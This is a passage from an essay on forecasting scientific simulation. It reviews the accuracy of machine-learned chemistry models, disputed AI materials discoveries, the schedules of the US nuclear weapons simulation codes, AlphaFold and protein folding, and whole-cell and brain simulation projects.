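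Other groups have since tested Skala on problems outside its training data, including solids, since it was trained only on molecules and atoms. In *Native implementation of the machine-learned Skala exchange–correlation functional in CP2K* (2026), Pototschnig, Pöschel and colleagues found that it predicted the energies of 13 forms of ice to within about 0.3 kcal/mol on average. It was about as good as widely used hybrids at predicting band gaps, which determine whether a material conducts electricity, but its average error of 0.43 electronvolts is large compared with silicon's band gap of about 1.1 electronvolts. Skala also consistently underestimated the spacing between atoms in crystals.

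Trushin and Kühne (2026), in *Beyond the Ground State*, tested Skala on molecules that have absorbed energy, for example from light. Skala had the smallest errors for the excitation energies of 12 small molecules. For one class of excitation, its error was 0.17 electronvolts, compared with 0.41 to 0.51 for the conventional functionals. But it was worse than the older functional PBE0 at predicting the gap between two kinds of excited state, because PBE0 put both energies too low by similar amounts and its errors largely cancelled in the subtraction. A functional can therefore predict both energies more accurately and still do worse on the difference, which may be the quantity an engineer needs. Skala was also less accurate than PBE0 for excitations that move an electron from one part of a molecule to another.

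Some calculations fail by giving no answer, which is at least safer than giving a wrong one with no warning. *Molecular Implementation of the Machine-Learned Skala Exchange-Correlation Functional in CP2K through GauXC* (2026) reports 36 calculations that never settled on an answer. One likely contributor is that the program left out each atom's inner electrons, which Skala's training data included. When other chemists tried Google DeepMind's earlier learned functional, DM21, on compounds of transition metals such as iron, about 30% of the calculations failed to settle.

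Chemists disagree about how far to trust a learned formula. *Machine-learned exchange-correlation functionals for molecules, solids, and reactive surfaces* (2026) presents a rival functional and argues that Skala gives up mathematical rules that the true functional must obey. Luise and colleagues built a few of these rules into Skala and found that it came to satisfy another once its training data were varied enough. This is encouraging, but a rule that holds for the atoms tested could still fail elsewhere.

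The biggest obstacle may be the training data. Skala's training set has very little data on transition metals, which matter in catalysts, magnets and many enzymes. It also largely lacks molecules with strongly correlated electrons, for which the usual starting approximation (that each electron responds to the average of the others) is badly wrong. CCSD(T) is unreliable for many of these molecules, so it can't supply the training data for them. Luise and colleagues say that producing accurate data for them at scale will require scientific and computational advances.

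### Learning the forces

A machine-learned potential goes further and leaves out the electrons. It predicts the energy and forces from the positions of the atoms, which makes it a surrogate model for DFT. Its accuracy depends heavily on the DFT calculations used to train it.

Meta and its collaborators produced the largest public collection of DFT calculations on molecules. *The Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25) Dataset, Evaluations, and Models* (Levine, Shuaibi and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 140 million calculations, covering 83 elements and systems of up to 350 atoms. They used ωB97M-V, an accurate hybrid functional, and took 6.6 billion processor-core hours, or about 750,000 years on a single core. Meta ran nearly all of them on servers that would otherwise have been idle. Unlike the steps of molecular dynamics, these calculations don't depend on one another, so they can all run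 at once on enough machines. Even so, Meta had to start training its own potential before they were finished, and *UMA* (2025) reports results from a snapshot of about 75 million.

Levine and colleagues tested potentials on kinds of molecules that they had held back from training. The medium-sized UMA model had an average error of 1.38 kcal/mol. Two kinds of problem were much harder:

- Adding or removing an electron gave errors of roughly 3 to 8 kcal/mol, depending on the model.
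- Changing the spin state (how the electrons' magnetic directions line up) gave errors of about 6 to 10. Larger models helped only modestly, and the team doubts that size alone will solve this.

Progress can be quick where the cause is clear. Most of these potentials ignore atoms more than a few atomic widths apart, so early versions did badly on molecules at a distance from one another. A later small version of UMA cut that error from about 4.5 to 0.7 kcal/mol. Training is getting cheaper too. *DPA4* (2026) reports an error of 0.92 on one OMol25 test after about 8,800 hours on a high-end graphics processor, while an early medium-sized UMA needed 129,000. (The comparison is somewhat unfair, since Meta trained UMA on crystals and surfaces as well as molecules.)

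All these errors measure disagreement with DFT, which has errors of its own. Kumar and colleagues instead compared potentials with laboratory measurements of battery liquids. UMA ranked the liquids' densities almost perfectly, but overestimated them by about 8.5% on average. The researchers attribute the overestimate to the DFT functional, which makes molecules attract one another slightly too strongly, and to the potential's neglect of long-range forces. A researcher who knew about such a consistent error could correct for it. Two potentials trained only on inorganic crystals did far worse, and some of their simulations failed.

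The potentials have mixed results on tests further from their training data. Lee and Dieng used five leading potentials to calculate the energy of two bare protons at different distances. Protons repel each other according to Coulomb's law, which is in school textbooks, yet the potentials could not reproduce the curve. No chemist would use them for that problem, so the failure is weak evidence about their everyday accuracy. But it shows that the potentials had not learned one of the simplest laws behind their training data, even from more than 100 million examples. A designer therefore can't assume that they will follow the correct physics when a structure is unfamiliar.

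Bochkarev, Lysogorskiy and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the extremes*, measured how much accuracy a potential can lose on unfamiliar structures. They trained one on 118 million material structures, and its average error on similar structures was 0.013 electronvolts per atom. The error rose to 7.3 electronvolts per atom, more than 500 times larger, when they tested it on a collection they had generated to be as varied as possible, with strange mixtures and arrangements of elements. They call this a worst case, and most studies of materials never involve such structures. But a second potential, trained on only 1.7 million structures from the varied collection, had errors of 0.014 on the strange structures and 0.023 on the ordinary ones. For new technology, the variety of training data may matter more than the amount.

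### Predicted materials and real ones

In November 2023 Google DeepMind announced GNoME, a system that generated candidate crystals, used a neural network to estimate which would be stable, checked the promising ones with DFT and retrained the network on the results. It produced 2.2 million structures and rated about 380,000 of them as the most stable. "Stable" here means that, at absolute zero, the crystal has lower energy than any known mixture of other compounds of the same elements. As evidence that the predictions were sound, DeepMind reported that laboratories had independently made 736 of the structures.

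The materials chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the results and found little evidence of compounds that were new, believable and useful. Many of the predicted compounds looked like small variations on known ones. Cheetham and Seshadri also objected to the word "materials", which they would reserve for substances with some demonstrated use. DeepMind stood by its claims and pointed to the hundreds of structures that laboratories had already made. Both sides can be right, because the 736 matches show that GNoME can find crystals that exist, but not what share of the remaining candidates could be made or whether they would be useful.

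A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, tried to make compounds that simulations had predicted. AI chose the recipes, and robots mixed the powders, heated them and identified the products from the way they scattered X-rays. The team reported that in 17 days it had made 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted. The chemists Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and their colleagues re-examined the data and concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They found that the automatic X-ray analysis was unreliable and argued that the predictions had ignored disorder. The simulations placed each element at its own sites in the crystal, but in a real sample two elements often share the same sites at random. Many of the "new" compounds were probably known, disordered ones.

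Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab project, accepted that a human expert could analyse the X-ray patterns better, and said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. The project did show that robots can choose and carry out recipes around the clock. The claim of discovery is much harder to defend. Running the same simulations on faster computers would not have fixed this, because they modelled perfectly ordered crystals at absolute zero, which were not what the furnace made.

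Laboratory testing also takes time. At A-Lab's pace of 58 attempts in 17 days, one such laboratory would need about 300 years to try all 380,000 of GNoME's best candidates. Three hundred laboratories could do it in about a year, or a better simulator could shorten the list. Luise and colleagues say that current screening often sends too many candidates to the laboratory, where a large fraction fail.

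### Drugs designed by computer

Similar hopes go back at least to October 1981, when *Fortune* magazine put computer-designed drugs at Merck on its cover and presented them as the next industrial revolution. The reasoning was that many drugs work by fitting into a pocket in a protein, so if chemists knew the pocket's shape, a computer could help them design a molecule to fit.

Computers slowly became a normal part of drug research. Merck's glaucoma treatment dorzolamide, one of the first drugs developed with their help, reached patients in 1995, and several HIV drugs followed within a year or so. In these projects, chemists relied on measured protein structures and still made and tested many candidate molecules, so computers guided experiments rather than replacing them.

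One reason is that predictions of binding strength are sensitive to small errors in energy. Binding strength follows the same kind of formula as reaction rates, so an error of only 1.4 kcal/mol changes the prediction tenfold. The molecule also has to push water out of the pocket, and the protein bends, sometimes over times much longer than a simulation can cover. Programs can now predict most protein structures, which helps with the shape of the pocket, but much of the binding calculation remains.

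The more important reason is that binding is only part of the problem. A molecule can fit its target perfectly and still poison the liver, or the target may have little to do with the disease. About nine in ten drug candidates that enter human trials fail. Jack Scannell and colleagues calculated in 2012 that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research spending, after inflation, had halved roughly every nine years since 1950. Computing became enormously cheaper over those decades, but drug development did not become cheaper overall. This trend has several possible causes, including stricter regulation and the difficulty of improving on existing drugs, and it doesn't show that computer-aided design was useless.

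The approach has kept improving. Zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug whose developers relied heavily on physics-based simulation of binding, entered the final phase of human trials in 2023, 42 years after the *Fortune* cover.

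## Estimating the time to write the code: nuclear weapons simulation

A simulation needs a program as well as a good method and a fast computer, and writing the program for a large simulator can take most of a decade. Some of the best evidence comes from the American nuclear weapons laboratories, where several teams worked on nearly the same simulator in the 1990s. The teams had plenty of money and a fixed deadline, and a physicist at one of the laboratories studied how each project turned out.

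### Simulation in place of nuclear tests

The United States conducted more than 1,000 nuclear tests, the last in September 1992. Until then, tests showed whether a design worked, and simulation played a supporting role. Larzelere (2009) explains in *Delivering Insight* that most of the older codes worked in only one or two dimensions, which meant assuming that a weapon was symmetrical. When a simulation disagreed with a test, scientists adjusted numerical "knobs" in the code until the match improved.

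After nuclear testing ended, scientists could no longer correct a simulation against a new explosion. The remaining weapons were also ageing, and cracks and corrosion aren't symmetrical, so scientists had to simulate them in three dimensions instead of two. That takes far more computing, because a square grid with 1,000 cells along each side has a million cells, while a cubic grid has a billion.

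In 1996 the US Department of Energy launched the Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative (ASCI) to build simulators good enough to certify nuclear weapons without testing. In *Lessons Learned from ASCI*, Post (2004) gives a 2004 deadline and says the programme had spent about $6 billion by early that year. Larzelere counts from the first funding in October 1995 and gives a 2005 deadline and a cost of just over $5.2 billion for the decade. Both totals include supercomputers as well as code.

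Planners set the deadline by when the simulators would be needed, rather than by estimating how long the programming would take. They expected most of the scientists who had worked on real tests to retire within about ten years, and they wanted those people to check the new simulators against the old test data. They also thought ageing might begin to affect the weapons by then.

The laboratories had been simulating nuclear weapons for about 50 years, so they knew what the code had to do and had test results to compare it with. But they had never run a large software project. Small groups, often with one main author, had written their earlier codes.

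### Eight years of work in three and a half

Douglass Post, then at Los Alamos National Laboratory, and his colleague Richard Kendall studied the records of the ASCI code projects at Los Alamos and Livermore. They concluded that a team needed about eight years to write a code with the minimum ability to simulate a nuclear explosion in three dimensions. Managers had allowed about three and a half years and changed the requirements six months before the first milestone was due.

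Post writes in his summary that three of five projects missed that milestone, and that the two that met it had more than eight years of experience. His table, however, gives results for six projects, four of which missed it. He probably left Blanca out of the summary, a project that missed the milestone even though it was about eight years old. On team size, Post says a code needs at least 10 to 20 professionals, while Post and Votta (2005), in *Computational Science Demands a New Paradigm*, put the figure at 15 to 30.

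Post and Votta follow six projects up to 2004, and use the names of birds to keep them anonymous:

- Egret and Jabiru met all their milestones. Both had a head start of about five years on the programme.
- Hawk and Kite started in mid-1996 and missed their first milestones. Managers then gave them more realistic goals, and after eight years they were beginning to succeed.
- Finch and Gull never succeeded, and the laboratories gave their resources to the other four.

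A third of the projects succeeded on schedule, a third succeeded late and a third failed. Post and Votta considered this typical of large code projects. They expected most new simulation projects to do worse, because few institutions had as much experience or money as the weapons laboratories.

Management at the two laboratories blamed the code teams for the missed milestones and punished some of the teams. Post thinks the milestones were missed because upper management had never made a realistic estimate of how long the work would take. The evidence supports this, since the two projects that finished on time had started years before ASCI existed.

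### A formula for the schedule

Post also gives a formula for estimating the schedule from the program's size in function points, which measure what a program does instead of how many lines it contains. Connolley's *An Empirical Study of Function Points Analysis Reliability* credits the idea of function points to Allan Albrecht. To find the size, an analyst counts the program's inputs, outputs, queries, internal files and connections to other programs, multiplies each count by a weight and adds up the results.

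If F is the number of function points, the formula is:

time in months = 1.6 × F<sup>0.47</sup> + delay

For a code with 4,800 function points, F<sup>0.47</sup> gives an estimate of about 54 months, or four and a half years, for an ordinary industrial project. The factor of 1.6 raises this to 7.2 years to allow for the extra difficulty of weapons codes, including secrecy rules, computers that kept changing and the need to invent new algorithms. The delay for recruiting people, getting them security clearances and training them can add up to a year and a half, bringing the total to as much as 8.7 years.

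The table shows Post's figures for the six projects with a recorded result.

| Project | Function points | Estimated years needed | Age at first milestone (years) | Met the milestone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASCI A | 4,800 | 8.7 | 3 | No |
| ASCI B | 4,000 | 7.6 | 9 | Yes |
| Antero | 2,900 | 6.6 | 4 | No |
| Shavano | 4,800 | 8.1 | 3.5 | No |
| Blanca | 3,800 | 7.4 | 8 | No |
| Crestone | 2,900 | 6.7 | 8 | Yes |

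If a project should succeed once it is older than its estimate, the formula is right for every project except Blanca, or five of the six. This is a weak test because no project was between four and eight years old at the milestone, so a rule that every code takes five years, or seven, would have done equally well. Hawk and Kite are better evidence for eight years, since they started with the programme and took about that long, although by then they were working towards revised goals.

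The formula is more sensitive to the exponent than to the program's size. Doubling the number of function points lengthens the work by only 39%, before any delay. Post gives a range of 0.4 to 0.5 for the exponent, which for 4,800 function points means 5.5 to 10.7 years with the full delay. Even 5.5 years is two years longer than managers allowed.

The formula is harder to use on a simulator that doesn't exist yet, because a forecaster has no lines to count and must guess the size from a description of what the simulator should do. Post calculated function points from the number of lines in each code, assuming for example that 53 lines of C++ make one function point. AcqNotes' *Software Estimation* advises against converting in this direction because it adds error. The figure for ASCI A looks wrong. Its 184,000 lines should give no more than about 3,500 function points, which would reduce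 its estimate from 8.7 years to 7.7.

Hiring more programmers does not necessarily help. Post argues that a team's size is limited by how many people can coordinate their work, and its progress by how fast people can think. AI programmers might relax the second limit. Crestone succeeded with 12 people, while Blanca had 35 and failed.

Spending eight years on the code can remove most of the benefit of simulation. In the earlier example of forty three-month test cycles, the simulator saved time only if it took less than nine years to build. A team that spent eight years on the code would have one year left for everything else, including validation.

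### Why joining the parts is hard

A nuclear weapon has two explosive stages. The first, called the primary, produces a nuclear explosion whose energy ignites the thermonuclear fuel in the second. Larzelere explains that the laboratories used to simulate the parts of a weapon separately and pass the results of one simulation to the next. This introduced errors, which they corrected with test data. Without new tests, they needed simulators that computed the interacting processes together.

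Programmers call this multiphysics coupling, and it is hard because each process changes the conditions for the others during the calculation. Suppose fuel burns faster as it gets hotter, and its temperature would rise 2.72-fold in a microsecond. One part of a program calculates the burning and another calculates the temperature. If they exchange results only once per microsecond, the burning part uses the starting temperature throughout, and the program predicts that the temperature only doubles. Each part has solved its own equation correctly, but the combined answer is 26% too low. Exchanging results ten times per microsecond cuts the error to about 5%, and a hundred times to about 0.5%, but more frequent exchanges require more computing.

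Real codes have many such exchanges. Five processes can interact in ten pairs, and each process may need its own grid and time step. Some events in a nuclear explosion take billionths of a second, while the ageing that might affect them takes years. The programmer has to connect these scales without losing the effects that matter.

Coupling also makes testing slower. Post and Votta recommend verifying and validating each component by itself, then progressively larger groups, and finally the whole code. The few studies they cite found about seven faults per 1,000 lines of Fortran, a language common in scientific computing. At that rate, a code of 500,000 lines would contain about 3,500 faults. If a coupled simulation gives a strange result, the cause could be a fault in one component, an error in how two components exchange data, or a wrong equation.

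Finch shows how easily people underestimate this work. The project tried to combine three existing codes, which sounds much quicker than writing a new one. It failed largely because its planners underestimated how hard it would be to integrate processes at different scales. Forecasters will make the same mistake if they add up the time needed for each component and assume that joining them is quick.

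Gull failed for a different reason. Post and Votta say it became an overly ambitious computer research project. Gull is almost certainly Blanca, since Third Bit's *Two Studies of ASCI (and no, that's not a typo)* reports that Blanca's team was so attached to advanced programming techniques that it never delivered the science. Post describes a similar failure that used more than half of Los Alamos's code-development resources and cost about $100 million. He concluded that better physics and mathematics mattered much more than better computer science. Supercomputers were changing every two years, and adapting to them was difficult enough without experimental programming methods.

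### What the programme achieved

ASCI met its main goals by 2005, according to Larzelere. It produced the first three-dimensional simulations of a primary explosion in fiscal year 2000, a secondary explosion in 2001 and a complete weapon in 2002. Larzelere had reasons to present ASCI favourably, since Livermore commissioned his history and he had helped to lead the programme in its early years. But his account is compatible with Post's, because several projects were pursuing the same goals and the programme could succeed even if most of them missed their milestones.

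If each of six projects has a one-in-three chance of finishing on schedule, and the chances are independent, there is a 91% chance that at least one will. The real chances were not independent, because the projects shared managers and deadlines. Still, a programme that can fund several teams is much more likely to have a code finished on schedule than a programme with only one. The extra teams do much less to shorten the schedule itself, because each still needs years to write its code.

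Livermore had calculated that its simulations needed 100 trillion calculations per second, more than 7,000 times what its best machine could do, and it had a computer that fast by October 2005, roughly on time. In *Mitigating the risks facing large-scale computational science*, Post (2005) called code development the greatest bottleneck in the field and estimated that each large code combining many effects would need 10 to 30 professionals for 5 to 10 years.

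The simulators still weren't finished in 2005. Larzelere writes that the work of validating the results and correcting the physics "was only beginning" that year. After the first decade, the laboratories had codes that could run the required simulations, but they still had to establish how far to trust them.

### How the laboratories certify weapons now

The laboratories still certify the weapons every year without nuclear explosions. One of their methods is to compare margins with uncertainties. Suppose a component needs at least 80 units of energy to work, and simulations predict it will receive 100, which leaves a margin of 20. If the prediction could be off by up to 5 units, the component will still work, but if it could be off by up to 25, the component may fail. To estimate the uncertainty, scientists run the simulation many times with small changes to the design.

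This method depends on experiments as well as code. The head of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the weapons laboratories, told the Senate that the agency conducts more than a thousand non-explosive tests on the stockpile every year, according to TASS's *US still has no technical need for explosive nuclear testing* (May 2026). GAO, the auditing agency of the US Congress, notes that the work relies on unique experimental facilities, many of which are decades old. NNSA's *FY 2026 Congressional Justification* (2025) lists about $3.2 billion for stockpile research, technology and engineering in fiscal year 2025.

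New measurements also still change the simulators. JASON (2026), a report by a group of scientists who advise the US government, says that tests before 2010 on plutonium as old as the stockpile's had shown no deterioration that mattered for a weapon's performance. Some effects of ageing then began to appear. NNSA started a ten-year research plan in 2021, and its laboratories have since used new experimental results to recalibrate their simulation tools. Nobody could have done this recalibration in 1996, however fast they programmed, because the measurements did not exist.

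People still disagree about whether all this is an adequate substitute for nuclear tests. President Trump ordered the government to resume nuclear weapons testing in October 2025. The Straits Times' *Top US official does not rule out resuming underground nuclear weapons tests* reported in March 2026 that the government was still deciding how to carry out the order. Some experts want explosive tests to check that ageing weapons work. But Energy Secretary Chris Wright told the Senate in May that there was no technical need for them, and that the heads of the laboratories had again certified the stockpile.

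Certification is also easier than designing something new. The laboratories are predicting how small changes affect weapons whose designs they tested before 1992, so most of their predictions stay close to existing data. Livermore's simulations of laser fusion had to go further beyond that data, and their predictions were less accurate. They had indicated that its National Ignition Facility would achieve ignition, meaning that fusion would release more energy than the laser delivered to the target. A major campaign to achieve ignition ended in 2012 without success, and the facility first achieved it in December 2022.

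### Two later programmes

Post later managed CREATE, a US Defense Department programme to write simulators for designing military aircraft, ships and antennas. *The Opportunities and Challenges for Computational Science and Engineering* (Post, 2007) presents CREATE's first three projects as a test of solutions to the problems he had found in earlier code projects. The department planned about twelve years of work from 2008, a far more generous schedule than ASCI's, which allowed three and a half years to reach a first milestone.

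CREATE's teams also released their software in stages. An early version of Kestrel, the simulator for aeroplanes, was available within about two years, and its developers then added to it in regular releases. It couples the airflow around an aircraft with the bending of its structure and the movement of its control surfaces. Engineers get something useful much sooner this way, and developers can use their complaints to guide the next version. The complete simulator still takes a long time to write, so a forecaster has to decide which version would be good enough for the job.

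The Department of Energy's Exascale Computing Project prepared about two dozen scientific simulators, and the software they depend on, for computers that can do a billion billion calculations per second. The project began in 2016 and cost about $1.8 billion. Its planners first expected it to take ten years but shortened the schedule to about seven, and the teams finished most of the technical work by the end of 2023.

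NERSC, the department's computing centre in Berkeley, once projected that an exascale machine would be possible, though costly, six years after the first petascale machine, which was a thousand times slower. It took 14 years, from 2008 to 2022, partly because of the cost. NERSC put the price of a machine for 2016 at about $750 million, and nobody bought one.

The project did well by its own measure. The target for one group of codes was to do at least 50 times as much work as they had on earlier supercomputers, and WarpX, which simulates particle accelerators, did about 500 times as much. But many of the teams started from existing codes and still needed about seven years to adapt and extend them for the new machines. The target was also mainly about speed, and a faster code does not necessarily make more accurate predictions.

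## Estimating the data: proteins, cells and brains

The weapons laboratories knew most of the physics they needed and had decades of test data to check it against. Biologists often don't know which molecules affect one another, or how strongly, and they can't find out by running a program for longer. The time it takes to build a biological simulator therefore depends heavily on how fast people can make measurements. Protein structure is a good test of this, because scientists tried to predict it both by simulating the physics and by learning from data.

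### Folding proteins with a supercomputer

A protein often folds from a loose chain into its working shape in less than a second. In December 1999 IBM announced a five-year, $100 million project to build Blue Gene, a computer that could simulate this folding. It was to perform more than a quadrillion operations per second, which Peterson (1999), in *Simplicity makes for superfast computing*, put at 500 times the speed of any existing computer. Crease (2003), in *IBM gears up to gene challenge*, wrote that simulating folding could transform medicine, since many deadly diseases may arise from misfolded proteins.

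IBM's own researchers, Allen, Almasi and colleagues (2001), promised less in *Blue Gene*. They wanted to learn more about how proteins fold and to explore new designs for very large computers. By 2005 a Blue Gene machine at Livermore was the fastest computer in the world, although it ran at only about a quarter of the planned speed. Communications of the ACM reported that IBM's team was using its biology software to simulate rhodopsin, a light-sensitive protein. But the project did not give biologists a general way to find a protein's shape.

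Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, explain why physical simulation struggled with even moderate-sized proteins. Simulations needed too much computing, a protein's stability depends on its surroundings, and the models of the physics weren't accurate enough. A folded protein is typically only 5 to 15 kcal/mol more stable than the unfolded chain, because thousands of attractions and repulsions mostly cancel. Small errors in the modelled forces can therefore favour the wrong shape.

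Physics-based simulation did eventually work on easy cases. In 2011 D. E. Shaw Research used its Anton computer to simulate 12 small proteins folding from loose chains. The proteins had between 10 and 80 amino acids, while a typical human protein has about 400.

### Learning from fifty years of structures

AlphaFold, a neural network from Google DeepMind, instead learned from protein structures that biologists had already measured. Since 1971 biologists have deposited these structures in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. Jumper and colleagues put the total at around 100,000 different proteins, each of which took months to years of work. If each took one scientist a year, the archive took 100,000 years of labour. Biologists did that work in about 50 years by studying thousands of proteins at once.

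AlphaFold also used a collection of about 2.2 billion protein sequences, which are far cheaper to measure than structures. When two amino acids touch in a folded protein, a change in one often comes with a compensating change in the other. Comparing the same protein across many species therefore gives hints about which amino acids touch. The network combines these hints with patterns from known structures. Its designers also built in some geometry, for example that the distances between any three amino acids have to form a triangle.

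Every two years since 1994, researchers have tested their methods in CASP, a contest to predict protein structures before they are published. *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy* reports that the methods improved slowly until 2016 and still failed on difficult proteins. In the 2020 contest, AlphaFold's median error for protein backbones was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. Training took about 11 days on 128 processor cores. A later version could predict the shape of a protein with 384 amino acids in about a minute.

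People on both sides of the argument about simulation cite AlphaFold. The history of protein folding research is a nearly ideal example for those who think data must come first. IBM tried to simulate folding from physics, but the breakthrough came only when a neural network could learn from decades of laboratory work. *Starting at Go* (Rothman, 2023) likewise describes AlphaFold as built on that work and on earlier statistical methods.

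But the other CASP teams could use the same public archive, and the best of them had errors almost three times as large. The difference came from better ideas, more computing or both. Gustaf Ahdritz and colleagues later retrained an open-source copy of AlphaFold on smaller samples. With 10,000 protein chains it was almost as accurate as with the full set, and with 1,000 it still beat DeepMind's first version from 2018. The archive held about 10,000 entries by around 2000, although many were near-copies of one another. A shortage of known structures had therefore probably stopped being the main constraint well before 2020. This supports Forethought's point that AI could find a lot in data people have already collected.

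AlphaFold gives much less support to King's idea of replacing measurement with computation. Few fields have an archive like the one it was trained on, for which thousands of laboratories recorded the same kind of result in the same format for decades. Forecasters should check whether a field has such an archive before using AlphaFold as a precedent for it.

Drexler's 1981 argument, that engineers could choose proteins that fold predictably, also held up fairly well. In 2003 David Baker's laboratory designed Top7, a protein with a shape unknown in nature, and the real molecule matched the design closely. That was 17 years before anyone could reliably predict the shapes of most natural proteins. But the design program used known protein structures, so even this easier approach needed data.

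### What AlphaFold does not predict

AlphaFold predicts the structure most likely to appear in the Protein Data Bank. It does not show how the chain folds, how long folding takes or how the protein moves afterwards. Many proteins work by moving. The 2021 version was much weaker on proteins whose shape depends mostly on contact with other proteins. Its accuracy also fell substantially when it had fewer than about 30 related sequences to compare. A newly invented protein has no related sequences, although designed proteins are often regular enough for such programs to predict.

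The network does estimate how reliable its prediction is for each part of a protein, which helps an engineer decide what to test. Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues (2021) report in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* that decades of experiments had determined structures covering 17% of the amino acids in human proteins. AlphaFold made confident predictions for 58%. Some of the remainder has no fixed shape to predict.

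DeepMind's AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA and with small molecules such as drugs. It doesn't predict how much of each protein a cell contains or how fast the cell's reactions run.

### Simulating a whole cell

*A Whole-Cell Computational Model Predicts Phenotype from Genotype* (Karr, Sanghvi and colleagues, 2012) describes the first simulator to include every gene with a known function in an organism. It simulates *Mycoplasma genitalium*, a bacterium with only 525 genes, and divides the cell's life into 28 processes, such as copying DNA and making proteins. Each process has its own model. The models run separately for each second of simulated time, then update a shared record of the cell's contents. Like the coupled weapons codes, this scheme assumes that the processes barely affect one another between updates.

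The team gathered more than 1,900 measured values from over 900 publications. Some were clearly wrong. For example, the published weight of DNA per cell was less than a third of the weight calculated from the chromosome. Much of the data came from other species because *M. genitalium* is hard to grow and study.

Computing was a smaller problem. *Genome-Scale Reconstruction of Microbial Dynamic Phenotype* reports that simulating one cell division takes ten hours, about as long as the real cell takes to divide, and *Summary of the DREAM8 Parameter Estimation Challenge* reports about a day on one processor core. At a day per run, changing each of the 1,900 numbers once to see its effect would take 1,900 core-days, or one day on 1,900 cores, since the runs are independent.

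Karr and colleagues tested the simulator by deleting genes one at a time, and it correctly predicted whether the cell could live without each one 79% of the time. A rule that called every gene essential would be right about 80% of the time, because earlier experiments had found that 382 of the roughly 480 protein-coding genes were essential. This comparison is rough, since the simulator made predictions for only 401 genes. The simulator also identified some genes that the cell could do without, which the simple rule never could.

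The simulator's wrong predictions helped the researchers find what it was missing. For example, it predicted that deleting a gene called *lpdA* would kill the cell, but real cells without the gene survived and grew slowly. The researchers searched the genome and found another enzyme that could probably do the same job. They couldn't have put this backup in the program before growing the cells, because nobody knew about it.

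Simulating larger organisms requires many more parameters. In 2020 the same laboratory published a simulator of the common gut bacterium *E. coli* with more than 19,000 parameters, ten times as many as the first. It covered 43% of the genes whose function biologists understood well.

### A cell made to be simple

Another way to reduce the data needed is to simplify the cell. The J. Craig Venter Institute removed genes from a bacterium until it had little beyond what it needed to grow and divide. *Essential metabolism for a minimal cell* reports that when the institute announced the cell in 2016, 149 of its genes, or about 31%, still had no fully specified function. Biologists couldn't place 79 of those genes in even a broad category.

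*Fundamental behaviors emerge from simulations of a living minimal cell* (Thornburg, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) describes a three-dimensional simulation of a slightly larger version, JCVI-syn3A, which has 493 genes. The model included more than 7,200 reactions. Most reaction rates came from measurements in related organisms, and the starting amounts of small molecules came mainly from *E. coli*, scaled to fit. Twenty minutes of the cell's life took eight to ten hours to simulate on a graphics processor, so the team simulated only eight cells this way.

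Four years later the group published a simulation of the whole cell cycle, from one cell to two. *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D* (Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues, 2026) simulates growth, metabolism, DNA copying and division together. According to the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides*, simulating the 105-minute cycle took six days on two graphics processors. That is about 80 times as long as the real cell takes. In simulated time, the average cycle length was within two minutes of the real one.

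Thornburg and colleagues used images of real cells to constrain how the simulated cell grew and repeatedly adjusted the simulation after comparing it with experiments, so the close match is not a blind prediction. But the simulation also reproduced other measurements, such as how long the cell's genetic messages last, which makes the agreement harder to dismiss.

ScienceBlog's *Scientists Simulate an Entire Living Cell Growing and Dividing in 4D* describes a simulation with two gaps. It leaves out clusters of ribosomes (the machines that make proteins) working on the same message, so it produces slightly too little of some proteins. It also pushes the two copies of the chromosome apart with an artificial force, because nobody knows how the real cell separates them. A complete simulation of the atoms would in principle reveal the mechanism, but it is far out of reach. Even the 2026 molecular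 model in *Compartment‐guided assembly of large‐scale molecular models with Bentopy*, which represents the same cell at half its diameter, could include only those small molecules for which someone had already worked out the forces.

The Illinois group traces this work to a series of publications that began in 2018. Simulating one division of a cell therefore took at least eight years, even though biologists had deliberately made that cell simple and it has only about one-fortieth as many genes as a human cell.

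### Virtual cells that learn from measurements

Several well-funded groups now hope to avoid listing every reaction by training neural networks on measurements of cells, much as AlphaFold was trained on protein structures. Most count the RNA copies of each gene in single cells, which shows roughly how active the gene is. Researchers switch a gene off or add a drug, and the network learns to predict how the activity of the other genes changes. These "virtual cells" are surrogate models, and they don't normally predict a cell's shape or the speed of its reactions.

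The data are growing quickly because one experiment can measure many cells. In February 2025, the company now called Tahoe Therapeutics released measurements of 100 million cancer cells after about 1,100 drug treatments. The same month, the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, a philanthropic organisation, announced a project to measure a billion cells. In June, the Arc Institute, a research non-profit, released State, a model trained on data from more than 100 million cells. It also started a yearly contest, modelled on CASP, in which entrants predict the effects of reducing the activity of genes in human stem cells. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has suggested that a full virtual cell is about ten years away.

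Deep-learning models have done poorly in tests against very simple rules. Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders (2025) compared seven models on data from cells in which researchers had activated 100 genes singly and 124 pairs of genes together. The models trained on all the single-gene results and half of the pairs, then predicted the other half. None of them beat a rule that simply added the two genes' separate effects. For example, if one gene raised the activity of a third gene by two units and the other raised it by three, the rule predicted a rise of five.

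Adding the effects can't predict interactions, such as two changes that are harmless alone but kill a cell together. A designer would most want a simulator to catch these cases, and the deep-learning models were no better at finding them. Henry Miller and colleagues replied later in 2025 that the usual scores barely distinguish a good prediction from an uninformative one. On their better-calibrated scores, several deep-learning models beat baselines such as always predicting the average response. Miller's group may be right about the scores, but beating an average is still far from replacing experiments. State and other recent models mainly predict the effects of known treatments in new types of cell, which is a different task, so the 2025 comparison doesn't settle how good they are.

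### A human brain in ten years

The most famous attempt to simulate a brain also began on a Blue Gene computer. In 2005 Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss university EPFL, started using one to simulate a small piece of rat brain. In July 2009 he told the TED conference in Oxford that building a human brain was not impossible and that his team could do it in ten years.

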